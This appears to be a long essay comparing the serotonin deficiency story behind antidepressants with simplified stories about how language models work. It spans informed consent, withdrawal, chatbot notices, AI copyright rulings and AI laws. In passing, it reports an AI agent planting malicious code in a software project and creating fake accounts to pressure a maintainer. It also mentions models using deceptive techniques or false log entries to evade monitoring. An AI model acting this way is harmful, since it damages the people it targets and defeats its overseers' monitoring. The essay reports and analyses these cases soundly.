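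The evidence on antidepressant withdrawal is weakest for long-term users, who have the most at stake. *Antidepressants withdrawal effects and duration of use* (Horowitz, Buckman and colleagues, 2025) found that longer use went with more severe and longer-lasting symptoms and much more difficulty stopping. But only about 18% of the people contacted responded, and those who had suffered most may have been more likely to respond. Baethge and colleagues note that three meta-analyses found no statistically significant link with length of treatment, although a link would be hard to detect in trials with few long-term users. *Post-acute withdrawal syndrome (PAWS) after stopping antidepressants* (Rennwald and Hengartner, 2025) found only seven studies of symptoms lasting six weeks or more. One of these, a small study, put the rate of such symptoms at 15%.

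A doctor can still give a useful warning about antidepressant withdrawal. According to the *Canadian Network for Mood and Anxiety Treatments (CANMAT) 2023 Update*, up to half of long-term users may have withdrawal symptoms, especially if they stop suddenly. The symptoms are generally mild to moderate and pass within weeks, but for some people they have been severe or lasted months. Most patients would surely want to know this before their first prescription, when they can still choose another treatment. Therapeutics Letter's *Antidepressant withdrawal syndrome* (2025) recommends that doctors discuss withdrawal then and record the patient's consent, ideally on a form.

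Doctors and patients give very different accounts of whether patients are told about withdrawal before starting antidepressants. In *General practitioners’ and psychiatrists’ attitudes towards antidepressant withdrawal*, about three-quarters of the doctors surveyed said they always or usually gave patients this information. The same article cites an online survey in which less than 1% of patients said they had heard anything about withdrawal, though those patients had chosen to take part and so were hardly typical. ICI Research, part of an advocacy group, surveyed 1,260 people prescribed SSRIs, and 30% recalled a discussion of withdrawal. Some doctors probably overstate how much they explain, and some patients probably forget warnings they heard while very unwell.

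The deficiency story makes it more harmful to leave patients unwarned about withdrawal. Withdrawal usually begins within days, and a patient who believes the pill tops up their serotonin will naturally take the new anxiety as a sign the shortage has returned. They may then go back on the drug for good. Mandy, another patient in the mindfulness study, had seemed to relapse whenever she tried to reduce her medication and assumed she would need it forever. After learning about withdrawal, she realised that those episodes might not have been "real relapses", and she came off the drug without relapsing over the two years of the study.

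### Does a false explanation spoil consent?

Whitaker (2025), a longstanding critic of psychiatric drugs, argues that the "insulin for diabetes" story has denied patients informed consent. Blease makes the argument more carefully. She quotes the bioethicists Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, who wrote that "even a single false belief can invalidate a patient's or subject's consent". In her view, doctors needn't explain all the neuroscience, but they should tell patients that nobody fully understands the causes of depression, that psychological and social causes are probably important, and that scientists disagree about how antidepressants work and how much they help.

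Möller and Falkai reply that we can judge whether antidepressants work without settling the serotonin theory, and they object to drawing conclusions about treatment from a review of what causes depression. An expert comment published by the Science Media Centre lists what a patient should discuss with a practitioner to give informed consent. The list covers treatment options, including their benefits, risks and side effects, but not mechanism.

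The defenders are right that a false explanation doesn't make every prescription defective. A patient might hear the serotonin story along with accurate information about benefits, withdrawal, therapy and how long to take the drug. If the patient would still choose the drug for the same reasons after the doctor retracted the story, the false belief did little damage. But a patient who turned down therapy because they believed talking couldn't replace a missing chemical did not understand the alternatives, and evidence that SSRIs beat placebo doesn't change that.

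Such a case would be harder to win in court. Montgomery's doctor had failed to disclose a risk, and the judges also considered whether she would have chosen a caesarean if she had known about it. A patient who complained about the serotonin story would have to answer, years after the appointment, whether a more accurate explanation would have changed their decision.

### The case for a comforting falsehood

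A severely depressed person may struggle to concentrate and blame themselves for being ill, and a doctor has perhaps ten minutes with them. The serotonin story is short, places the fault outside the person's character, and may persuade them to take a drug that helps. Hearing that researchers don't know what causes depression is not much comfort. Pedro Delgado, a psychiatrist whose own research convinced him that low serotonin doesn't cause depression, told NPR that uncertainty can harm people and that stress falls when they feel they understand what is wrong. One woman interviewed for *Management of treatment-resistant depression in primary care* said her medication was trying to control "this chemical imbalance or something" in her brain, and "it makes me feel safe".

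Blease answers that kindness and honesty do not conflict here, because people who believe the story expect a worse recovery. This argument is too simple, because the average effects on pessimism are small, and the woman who felt safe might well lose something if her doctor corrected her.

The argument from autonomy is stronger because it doesn't depend on the averages. A patient may reasonably decide that a moderate benefit isn't worth the sexual side effects or the risk of difficult withdrawal, and a doctor who uses a false story to persuade them otherwise has made that decision for them. In *Chemical Imbalance*, the medical student Abirramy Varatharajan points out that no doctor would use clever metaphors to persuade a feverish patient to take paracetamol. Lady Hale, one of the judges in Montgomery's case, said the doctor's opinion that caesareans were not in mothers' interests was a value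 judgment, and held that patients are entitled to apply their own values.

Doctors may not need the false serotonin story to comfort patients. "This isn't a weakness, it's an illness that often gets better, and this medicine helps some people" is just as short and gives a frightened patient much the same reassurance. To justify the false version, its defenders would need evidence that it comforts people in a way that a true one can't. A doctor can reasonably put off a detailed discussion until a very ill patient is well enough to follow it, but that is different from telling them something false, which they may still believe sixteen years later.

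### Confiding in a chatbot

A person who tells a chatbot about panic attacks or a failing marriage is also relying on their beliefs about the chatbot when they decide to confide in it. Montgomery's case concerned doctors, but its test is a good ethical standard here too. Before confiding, a reasonable person would probably want to know how often the advice is wrong, who can read the conversation, what happens if they mention suicide, and who else could help, and they can't infer any of this from the fact that the program predicts tokens.

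People may care about what a companion chatbot is as well as what it does. A lonely person may want to know whether anyone is really there, much as some people care how a contraceptive works for reasons other than its effectiveness. Calling the chatbot "autocomplete" doesn't answer that question, because producing one token at a time doesn't settle whether a system has experiences. It would be more useful to tell users that no human friend is writing the replies, that nobody has established that the program feels anything, and that the company can change or withdraw it.

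Doctors may also use a language model in a patient's care. A patient deciding whether to accept this would want to know whether the model has made diagnoses more accurate in trials, as GPT-4 did when researchers combined its assessments with doctors' own. They would also want to know whether the doctor checks the model's suggestions, where their records go, and whether they can refuse. If the model only drafts letters, its diagnostic accuracy matters much less, but privacy and mistakes in the record still matter.

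A written notice can't do everything the court asked of a doctor. Part of the test concerns what matters to the particular patient. A doctor who knows that a patient drives a lorry can mention drowsiness, but a standard notice is the same for everyone. A chatbot might be able to tailor a warning to someone with an eating disorder, but only after that person has disclosed the disorder.

### Two notices compared

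Suppose Rosa has taken an SSRI for six years and wants to ask a health chatbot how to come off it. One possible notice reads, "This is only autocomplete." Here is another, with invented figures:

> In our latest test, 6 out of 100 answers about medicines contained a mistake that could cause harm. We keep your conversations for two years, and our staff may read them. In another test, 1 in 10 people changed their minds about a treatment after using this chatbot, including some who had received bad advice. A pharmacist can also answer your questions.

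The first notice might put Rosa off completely, even if the chatbot were very accurate. Or it might reassure her, since autocomplete on her phone has never harmed her and she can't imagine it talking her into anything. She has no way to tell which reaction is right.

The second gives Rosa information she can act on. If she asks ten questions while reducing her dose, and each answer independently has a 6% chance of a harmful mistake, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46%. She might therefore use the chatbot to prepare her questions and get the doses from a pharmacist. Knowing that staff may read the conversation, she might leave out her drinking, though she should then tell the pharmacist about it. She could also write down what she wants from treatment before she starts, so that she can notice if the conversation changes her mind.

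The second notice has weaknesses too. Questions about coming off an SSRI may be harder than the average question about medicines, the figures go out of date whenever the company changes the model, and a company that designs its own test can make it easy. Rosa may also click past the notice without reading it.

One sentence about mechanism would improve the second notice: "The chatbot can sound just as confident when it is wrong." Rosa would then know that a confident tone is not a reason to skip calling the pharmacist.

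## Mechanism stories in regulation and the courts

A company may be breaking the law if it makes a misleading claim about how its product works, even if nobody can show that a particular customer believed it. American drug law has a specific rule about such claims.

### Serotonin and the drug regulators

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't approve most drug advertisements in advance, but it can act against misleading ones after they run. Under the federal regulations that Lacasse and Leo quote, an advertisement may count as false or misleading if it makes a claim about a drug's mechanism that qualified experts don't generally regard as established, unless it discloses this and explains the limits of the evidence. The regulations also bar companies from using favourable information that better evidence has invalidated.

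Pfizer's advertisements for Zoloft seem to have broken the first rule. In one, the company told viewers that scientists believed depression "could be linked with" an imbalance of serotonin. The rule requires more than a hedge like "could", and the company didn't explain how weak the evidence was.

The FDA sent ten warning letters to antidepressant makers between 1997 and 2005, none of them about serotonin. Lacasse began asking the agency about this in 2002 and got only one substantive answer, an email from a regulatory reviewer who wrote that "reductionistic statements" were an attempt to describe how the drugs work to people who read at or below the level of an eleven- or twelve-year-old. This explained why the advertisements were simple but didn't address whether they were true. Lacasse and Leo suspect that someone at the FDA had decided not to act. One reviewer's email can't establish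 that, and the agency may have cared more about advertisements that hid a drug's dangers.

Ireland's drug regulator did ban GlaxoSmithKline from claiming that paroxetine (Paxil) corrects a chemical imbalance, even in the leaflet that comes with the pills. Lacasse and Leo don't report the regulator's legal grounds, but European law put it in a stronger position than the FDA. Companies in the European Union can't advertise prescription drugs to the public, and a regulator approves the wording of each leaflet, which has to match the drug's official technical summary. The Irish regulator therefore only had to correct a document it was already responsible for, whereas the FDA would have had to challenge a campaign already running.

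This difference in powers can't be the whole explanation, because the FDA had a rule that fitted the case and didn't use it. The rule is well designed because it depends on what experts regard as established at the time. If researchers demonstrated a serotonin deficiency, the same rule would allow the advertisement.

### Collage or learning: the copyright cases

Copyright restricts copying, so judges have a practical reason to ask what a model keeps from its training data. If a model contains a copy of a photograph, a company that distributes the model may also be distributing the photograph. If the model has only learned from the photograph, the only copies may be the ones engineers made during training, possibly in another country.

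In January 2023 the illustrator Sarah Andersen and other artists sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, along with Midjourney and DeviantArt. Their complaint called Stable Diffusion a "collage tool". A collage is made from existing images, so the phrase implies that the program contains the artists' pictures. Judge William Orrick, in California, dismissed most of the complaint that October but let the artists amend it. He told them to explain what they meant by "compressed copies" and to give facts about how the program used the training images.

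The artists responded by citing research in which scientists had extracted near-copies of training images from such models, and a boast by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. In August 2024 Orrick let the copyright claims proceed, including the claim that the model itself contains protected work. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations are plausible, so Orrick has not found that Stable Diffusion is a collage tool or that it stores copies.

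Judge Orrick won't decide soon. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the next major hearing is on 29 September 2027, more than four and a half years after the artists sued. Copyright claims remain against all four defendants, who now include the AI company Runway. The first expert reports are due on 8 December 2026 and will probably have to address the storage question directly.

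A more flattering comparison, of models to human readers, is best known from *Bartz v. Anthropic*. Three authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, also in California, ruled that the training was fair use, an American exception to copyright that allows some copying without permission. He compared the models to "any reader aspiring to be a writer", and the authors' fear of competition to a complaint about teaching schoolchildren to write well.

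This comparison mattered less to the ruling than its fame suggests. Alsup assumed for the decision that the models kept compressed copies of the books, as the authors claimed, without deciding whether they did. It mattered more that the authors did not allege that Claude had given any user an infringing copy, and he noted that the case would have been different if it had. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria rejected the schoolchildren comparison because a child who learns to write can't help one person produce countless competing books. Like Alsup, he still ruled for the AI company, because the authors in his case had offered too little evidence that the model harmed their sales.

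Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books to build a library, and Alsup held that this was not fair use. The comparison to a human reader did not help the company here, because reading a stolen book doesn't excuse the theft. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case, so no appeal court reviewed Alsup's reasoning about training.

### The same model in an English court

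Stable Diffusion was also at the centre of *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), heard in the High Court of Justice. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability of scraping millions of them from its websites. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped its claim about training, because there was no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and its claim about infringing images, because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced them. Getty's trade mark claim succeeded to a limited extent, because some generated images carried its watermarks.

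Getty's main remaining copyright claim concerned the model itself. British law forbids importing an "infringing copy" of a work for business, and the definition includes an article whose making would have infringed copyright if it had happened in Britain. Getty accepted that Stable Diffusion contained none of its photographs, but argued that the model was still an infringing copy because engineers had copied the photographs onto servers to make it. Stability answered that an article must itself be a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy.

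Mrs Justice Joanna Smith agreed with Stability. She relied partly on an earlier case about computer games, in which a memory chip was an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held game data. Stable Diffusion's weights, by contrast, had never held a copy. She described them as the product of patterns and features learned during training.

For this, she relied on an unchallenged report by Professor Brox, an expert witness. He calculated that one of the training datasets took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early versions fitted into a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller. The dataset contained more than five billion images, so the file had less than one byte per image, which is less than a single typed letter takes up. Stability's chief executive had used much the same ratio to boast about compression.

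The calculation shows that the model can't store every image, but it could still store some. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images almost identical to ones in its training data, and that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and a few to memorise particular examples. They thought the main cause of memorisation was probably duplication, where the same image appears many times in the data. But Getty had no evidence that the model had memorised any of its photographs, and didn't claim that it had.

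The copyright ruling therefore depended entirely on the absence of stored copies, which neither side contested. It doesn't establish that image models store nothing, and a photographer who could extract their own picture from a model would have a different case. The parties had also argued over various analogies, most of them Stability's, but Smith found them too controversial to be of any real assistance and refused to mention them again.

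In December 2025 the High Court judge in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) gave Getty permission to appeal. She called the meaning of "infringing copy" a pure question of law that no court had previously considered for an AI model. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports in *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026. If the court accepts Getty's reading of the statute, a model could be an infringing copy even if it never stored anything, and the dispute about storage would no longer matter to this kind of claim.

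### Nine songs in Munich

A week after the English ruling, a court in Munich seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. According to RTÉ's *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, the court ruled that OpenAI infringed copyright both by memorising the lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in the chatbot's answers.

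According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, GEMA's evidence came from simple prompts that did little more than ask for the words or the chorus of a named song. The lyrics returned were too long and complex to be a coincidence, and both sides agreed that OpenAI had used them in training. The court also relied on computer science research showing that training data can become embedded in a model's weights. OpenAI objected that GEMA hadn't identified any specific data in the model that corresponded to a song. The judges decided that GEMA didn't have to, since anyone could retrieve the lyrics with a simple prompt.

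The storage finding was essential only to the first infringement, because a chatbot that displays a protected lyric has reproduced it however the lyric got there. GEMA would probably have won part of its case even if the court had accepted OpenAI's account of the weights. PwC Deutschland's *LG München* (2025) reports that the judges dismissed GEMA's separate claim that the chatbot had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters.

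The rulings in London and Munich conflict less than they seem to, because the courts had different evidence. The London case involved a huge collection of photographs, with no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. In Munich, the model had reproduced nine song lyrics on request. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, and the experts in the English case blamed this kind of duplication for memorisation. "The model stores its training data" and "the model only learns patterns" are therefore both too general. A court has to ask whether a particular model has kept a particular work, and the best test is usually to try to extract it. A failed attempt doesn't prove that the work is absent, since another prompt might succeed.

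The Munich ruling isn't final either. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the city's Higher Regional Court. GEMA has also won most of a second case in the lower court, against the music generator Suno, which can appeal. The July 2026 ruling covered six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Mambo No. 5", according to *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de. Suno denied direct copying but admitted using songs, including "Forever Young", during development. Tageblatt's *Gericht stärkt Urheberrechte gegen KI-Musikfirma Suno* (2026) reports that whether the AI stores the songs was again a central question.

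The European Union's highest court may settle some of this for the whole bloc. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the Munich judges saw no need to ask it for guidance, but mentioned a Hungarian case already pending there. That case concerns Google's Gemini chatbot and a publisher's news articles. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that in November 2026 an adviser to the court suggested Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright. The court often follows its advisers but doesn't have to. Liability for responses is easier to apply than liability for stored copies, because a judge can compare a response with the original text without knowing anything about the model's weights.

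### Notices that the chatbot isn't human

Several laws require companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine. An early Californian law, passed in 2018, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote. A newer one, SB 243, covers companion chatbots and has applied since January 2026. If a reasonable person might take the chatbot for a human, the company must make clear that it isn't one. The company must also remind users it knows to be children at least every three hours. New York requires similar reminders for users of any age. Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who mention suicide.

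These laws don't depend on a theory of how the chatbot works. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot by what it does, such as giving human-like responses and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. The law would still cover a chatbot that did these things but was built on a different principle, and the statement "this is not a human" would still be true.

The notice may not achieve much. Hardly anyone in the Searchlight Institute's poll thought that a person wrote a chatbot's answers, so most people already know what the notice tells them. People can also become attached to a companion they know is a machine. The procedure for users who mention suicide could easily matter more than the notice, because it changes what the chatbot does at a dangerous moment.

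### Declaring AI non-sentient

Some American legislators want to put a claim about AI minds into law. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems non-sentient and deny them legal personhood. It would also prevent them from marrying, owning property or running a company, and would hold people responsible for any harm the systems cause. A Missouri bill put the claim in its title, the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act.

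Keeping people responsible is a sensible aim, but it doesn't require the declaration, because sentience and legal personhood are different things. A company is a legal person even though it feels nothing. A dog can feel pain but isn't a legal person, and its owner can still be liable if it bites someone. Idaho separated the two questions in 2022 with a law that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment, without addressing which of them can feel.

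The Ohio bill's declaration would commit the state to an answer about sentience that no experiment has established. A defender could reply that the declaration is only a legal classification and that lawmakers often use convenient fictions. But if good evidence of sentience appeared later, Ohio judges would have to ignore it until the legislature changed the law, while Idaho's law could stay as it is.

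### The case for calling them products

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, offers a different way to keep companies responsible. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) argue that people should stop talking about generative AI as if it were human and describe it as a product. They would replace "the chatbot changed its mind" with "the chatbot produced inconsistent outputs".

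Williams and Tobin-Miyaji give two main reasons. People who credit a chatbot with empathy or self-awareness may give its advice too much weight, sometimes with terrible results. And if we talk as though the chatbot decided to do something, we may forget the company that designed it. In one of their examples, a mother asked ChatGPT to report what had gone wrong after her son became manic and delusional while using it, and it produced a long account of its failures. They point out that this text resembled an error analysis, but that the chatbot had no special insight into its own workings. The tracing of Claude's arithmetic supports them up to a point, since the model described a method of adding that it hadn't used.

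EPIC has turned the idea into model legislation, the People-First Chatbot Bill, which would make developers liable for harm their chatbots cause. Here the people proposing a rule have themselves connected it to a way of describing the technology. But the bill is a proposal, and their article doesn't show that the description persuaded any legislature.

The weak part of the argument is its account of how language models work. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji write that the models string likely words together and "cannot" be aware of what the words mean, and they conclude that made-up answers are inevitable. Neither claim follows from word prediction alone. They also describe artificial general intelligence as far from reality and treat the danger from autonomous systems as hypothetical, but six months later an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

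Their evidence that human-like language does harm is also weaker than they suggest. Neither Inie's human-like product descriptions nor Chen's companion video raised trust overall. Companion chatbots, which talk to lonely people for months, might have a much larger effect than a short description or a video. If so, that would be a stronger reason to regulate how companies design these chatbots than how journalists write about them.

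Avoiding human-like words can also make a description less informative. "The system produced outputs that included account registrations" poorly describes an agent that created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. An investigator needs to know what the accounts were for, and can use words like "pressure" without deciding whether the agent had feelings about it.

EPIC's legal conclusion doesn't depend on its theory of language models. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed in a case brought by a mother whose son had killed himself. She treated the app as a product insofar as the claims concerned defects in its design, and didn't need to decide whether it understood anything. A company should answer for a dangerous design whether the program is a simple word predictor or something much more capable. If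 lawyers base that duty on the claim that chatbots can't understand, a company could try to escape it by producing an expert who says they can.

### Rules based on scale and incidents

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the most powerful models, mostly without addressing the question of understanding. SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers who have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including publishing a plan for how they test for and reduce catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and carries fines of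 up to $1 million for a first violation.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it. A prosecutor normally has to prove what a thief intended, but this definition doesn't require proof that the model intended anything. The risk must also involve killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, so the law leaves many smaller harms to other rules.

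The law uses some mental language. One kind of reportable incident is a model using "deceptive techniques" against its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The definition is about techniques and their effects, so it could still apply if a company argued that a word predictor can't deceive anyone. A false log entry can defeat a monitoring system whatever the model understood when it wrote it.

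A discovery about whether language models understand or feel would change almost none of this, but advances in engineering could change more. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations is based on the assumption that dangerous abilities require enormous amounts of computing, and a developer who found a way to train an equally capable model with less computing could fall below it. To keep up with such changes, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

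## How the two stories were corrected

Researchers published doubts about the serotonin deficiency theory for decades before most patients heard about those doubts. Lacasse and Leo contrasted the advertisements with the science in 2005, seventeen years before Moncrieff's umbrella review made the news. *From Serotonin to Neuroplasticity* lists several other papers that question the theory, including one suggesting that depressed people have too much serotonin. In 2019 the Royal College of Psychiatrists, the profession's main body in Britain, called the idea that antidepressants correct a chemical imbalance an "over-simplification".

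Few patients read psychiatric journals or position statements. The umbrella review cites surveys suggesting that at least 80% of the public thought scientists had established that a chemical imbalance causes depression. Drug companies had paid to spread the idea, and nobody had a similar budget to correct it. Ronald Pies, an American psychiatrist, dismissed it as an "urban legend" in 2011, but in a magazine for psychiatrists. Three years later, in the Psychiatric Times article *Nuances narratives and chemical imbalance debate*, he asked whether influential colleagues should have tried harder to correct it.

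The umbrella review appeared on 20 July 2022 and reached far more people. A month later, *Chemical imbalance theory of depression* (Horowitz and Moncrieff, 2022) reported that the review was among the 400 most shared of 21 million papers ever tracked. Horowitz and Moncrieff's article about it on The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, had more than 1.3 million readers. By June 2023, people had downloaded the review over a million times, according to King's College London's *A response to “The serotonin theory of depression”* (2023).

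The news astonished many patients. Schroder and colleagues describe people who felt that advertisements and their own doctors had duped them. Within days, a Boston radio station aired an hour with a psychiatrist who took calls from listeners. Some were still convinced that a chemical imbalance had caused their depression.

### "Psychiatry never taught it"

Pies and George Dawson, another American psychiatrist, replied in Psychiatric Times two weeks after the review came out. They compared the news to a headline announcing that black bile, one of the four fluids of medieval medicine, doesn't cause depression. They wrote that academic psychiatrists, standard textbooks and professional organisations had never promoted a chemical imbalance theory, at least in the United States. Dawson had looked through thirty years of psychopharmacology textbooks and journals and found no reference to a "chemical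 imbalance theory" of mental illness.

Ang, Horowitz and Moncrieff had also searched the academic literature and published a very different answer earlier in 2022. According to Drug Discovery Trends, they found considerable support for the serotonin theory in research papers and some support in many textbooks, although some of the textbooks presented the idea as provisional.

Both results can be correct, because the two searches were for different things. Hole Ousia's *real psychiatry* (2019) quotes Dawson's comment on a photograph of his textbooks, that they contained "not a single mention of 'Chemical Imbalance'". A book could say that reduced serotonin activity contributes to depression without using the phrase "chemical imbalance". Dawson's search would miss that book, but Ang and colleagues would count it as support for the theory.

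In Psychiatric Times' *Debunking two chemical imbalance myths again*, Pies distinguishes a theory from a hypothesis. He argues that a real theory of mental illness would need a network of validated hypotheses, and that psychiatry never had one for chemical imbalances. But he concedes that many psychiatrists in the 1980s and 1990s promoted some version of the hypothesis about serotonin and related chemicals. A patient who heard that hypothesis in a clinic would hardly care whether it qualified as a theory. Some psychiatrists use the disputed term themselves, including Möller and Falkai, who list "the chemical imbalance theory" among the more complex theories that replaced the original serotonin hypothesis.

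Pies and Dawson also quote a 1967 article in which Schildkraut and his colleague Seymour Kety warned that finding a chemical abnormality wouldn't prove that depression was inherited, because a difficult childhood might cause lasting changes in brain chemistry. The passage shows that Schildkraut and Kety rejected a purely chemical account of depression, but not that they rejected the idea of an abnormality, since they were discussing where one might come from.

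Searching textbooks can't show what doctors told patients. Dawson calls patients' reports anecdotal in Real Psychiatry's *Chemical Imbalance Theory* (2022), but he also asks any doctor who has used the phrase, even as a metaphor, to reconsider. Pies accepted in 2014 that some psychiatrists had undoubtedly used it without giving patients any wider context. Another psychiatrist, Murrough, told Psychiatric News' *Finding a Balance in the Chemical Imbalance Theory* that clinicians had long emphasised to patients that depression was far more complex. Some surely had, but the students in Schroder's survey mentioned doctors and therapists far more often than psychiatrists, so much of the teaching probably came from outside psychiatry. Psychiatrists can fairly say that they didn't do most of it, though patients were complaining about what doctors in general had told them.

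Sarah Jones, a reader who commented on a British article about the coverage, thought some clinicians had been "slightly too defensive". She wrote that if they were honest, they would admit the explanation had been a common shorthand.

### From "not serotonin" to "the drugs don't work"

The same article, *The serotonin theory of depression: how the media got it all wrong* in The Pharmaceutical Journal, quotes the headline "Antidepressants study casts doubt on drugs taken by 8m people". The umbrella review was about what causes depression, and its methods couldn't measure how well antidepressants work. Readers nevertheless quickly drew conclusions about the treatment from its findings about the cause.

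The publicity encouraged this. The announcement, carried in Medical Xpress' *No evidence that depression is caused by low serotonin levels* (2022), reported that the review "calls into question what antidepressants do". Strictly, that is about how the drugs work, not whether they help, but few people will notice the difference in a news story. Philip Cowen objected that the press release implied antidepressants could work only by correcting an existing imbalance, which no current theory claims. In *Depression is probably not caused by a chemical imbalance in the brain*, Moncrieff and Horowitz (2022) went further than the review. Pies and Dawson quote their statement that it is "impossible to say that taking SSRI antidepressants is worthwhile".

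Four days after the review, Moncrieff published a clarification. She explained that the review did not show that antidepressants don't work, and that patients should not stop taking them suddenly. Her critics added to the confusion. Psychiatric Times reprinted Pies and Dawson's reply as *Serotonin or Not, Antidepressants Work* (2022), with a line under the title promising a refutation of "the latest claim that antidepressants don't work". The review had not made that claim.

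The mistake is easy to make if you think the serotonin story was the original reason for prescribing the drugs. *Is the serotonin hypothesis dead?* (Borgogna and Aita, 2022) calls it the "primary justification" for prescribing SSRIs. It may well have been the reason many patients heard, but the scientific case rests on trials against placebo, and those results hold whether or not anyone's serotonin was low. Many drugs work by unknown means. Dawson checked the official prescribing information for 18 multiple sclerosis drugs approved in America since 1993 and found the mechanism listed as unknown for 17.

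Horowitz and Moncrieff doubt the benefit of antidepressants because of the trial results. They point out that the drugs beat placebo by an average of about two points on a 52-point scale, and argue that neither patients nor doctors would notice so small a difference. This argument doesn't depend on whether depressed people have a serotonin deficiency.

They are more convincing about long-term use. Most trials last six to eight weeks, but many patients take the drugs for years. Beyond the trial period, doctors have to rely partly on guesses about what the drugs do, so the mechanism matters most there. Doctors would have less reason to worry about years of use if an antidepressant replaced something missing, as insulin does, than if it altered a brain that had no deficiency.

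But Horowitz and Moncrieff then compare antidepressants to alcohol, which can numb sadness for an evening without treating its cause. This comparison is another simplified mechanism story. Even if antidepressants do numb emotions, their long-term risks needn't resemble those of drinking.

Pharmacists worried that the coverage would lead people to refuse or stop treatment. The prescribing figures don't show a clear effect. *Continuing antidepressants or not*, a June 2026 article, reports that nearly four million people in Australia take antidepressants and that the number rises every year. In England, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *New antidepressant prescriptions lower than pre-pandemic levels, study finds* reports that fewer people are starting the drugs than before COVID-19, but the research doesn't explain why. The pandemic changed how people consulted doctors so much that we can't attribute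 the fall to the review. To find out whether the news made people stop taking antidepressants, researchers would need to compare how many stopped in the weeks before and after 20 July 2022.

The Australian and New Zealand psychiatrists' college updated its website in 2022 to reflect the view that antidepressants don't correct a chemical imbalance. At the time, the website of Britain's National Health Service said "it's thought that SSRIs work by increasing serotonin levels in the brain". A reader who already believed in a serotonin deficiency would probably have taken that sentence as confirmation, even though it doesn't mention one.

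### What Bender disowned

Bender answered critics of the phrase "stochastic parrot" in May 2026, five years after the paper. She wrote that it is a description or a metaphor, not an argument or an empirical hypothesis, and that she had never applied it to all AI.

Bender is right that the phrase "stochastic parrots" was never about all AI. The 2021 paper describes language models, and a program that spots tumours in X-rays isn't one. She had also argued in January that "artificial intelligence" doesn't refer to a coherent set of technologies, so she probably wouldn't want one label for all of it. In a post that year, Margaret Mitchell narrowed the phrase further by distinguishing language models from AI systems, which she doesn't count as stochastic parrots. If a chatbot with web search and other tools is an AI system in her sense, the phrase no longer covers the products that most people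 use.

Calling the phrase a metaphor protects it from criticism less than Bender suggests. Calling a politician a weathercock is also a metaphor, but it is unfair if the politician has held the same views for thirty years. The 2021 passage explained the metaphor in literal terms, and the experiments on Othello models and Claude are evidence against at least the word "haphazardly". Bender has also told audiences that the only thing a large language model "learns" is which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. That is a claim about what training leaves inside a program, which researchers can investigate.

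Some critics think the description is out of date. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) says that the phrase was coined for models that had only learned to predict text, and that today's models are nothing like them. It accuses one writer of leaving the public "wildly less equipped" to understand AI. The article overstates the difference, since today's models begin with the same kind of training, but its complaint is fair when someone uses the old description to predict what a new model can't do.

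The phrase "stochastic parrots" is hard to refute conclusively because people use it to make different claims: that a model copies its training text, that it can't reason, that its words have no connection to real objects, or that nobody is accountable for what it writes. The proof of VP ≠ VNP is strong evidence against the claim that a model can only copy, but it has no bearing on who is accountable. People change the subject if they respond to the proof by saying the phrase was always about accountability, or if they think the proof settles accountability too.

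Mitchell defends the phrase "stochastic parrots" as a name for an error. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that a fluent program must be intelligent. She is right that fluency alone doesn't prove intelligence. But predicting tokens doesn't prove a lack of intelligence either, though many people who repeat the phrase think it does.

At least one sympathetic writer has partly moved on from the parrot analogy. In *🎯🦜*, Salvaggio (2026) gives a close reading of what he calls an "increasingly contested analogy". In Cybernetic Forests' *On flocks*, he says he is "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for systems of AI agents, which he prefers to call "stochastic flocks". The new term reflects the difference between agents and a lone text predictor, but it may cause the same trouble if people use it to decide what a group of agents can't do.

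### What each side was defending

Pies and Dawson disowned a story that they blamed largely on advertisers and the media, whereas Bender disowned other people's uses of a phrase that she and her co-authors had made famous. She has more authority than anyone to say what they meant by the phrase, but that authority doesn't extend to whether it is true of a particular model.

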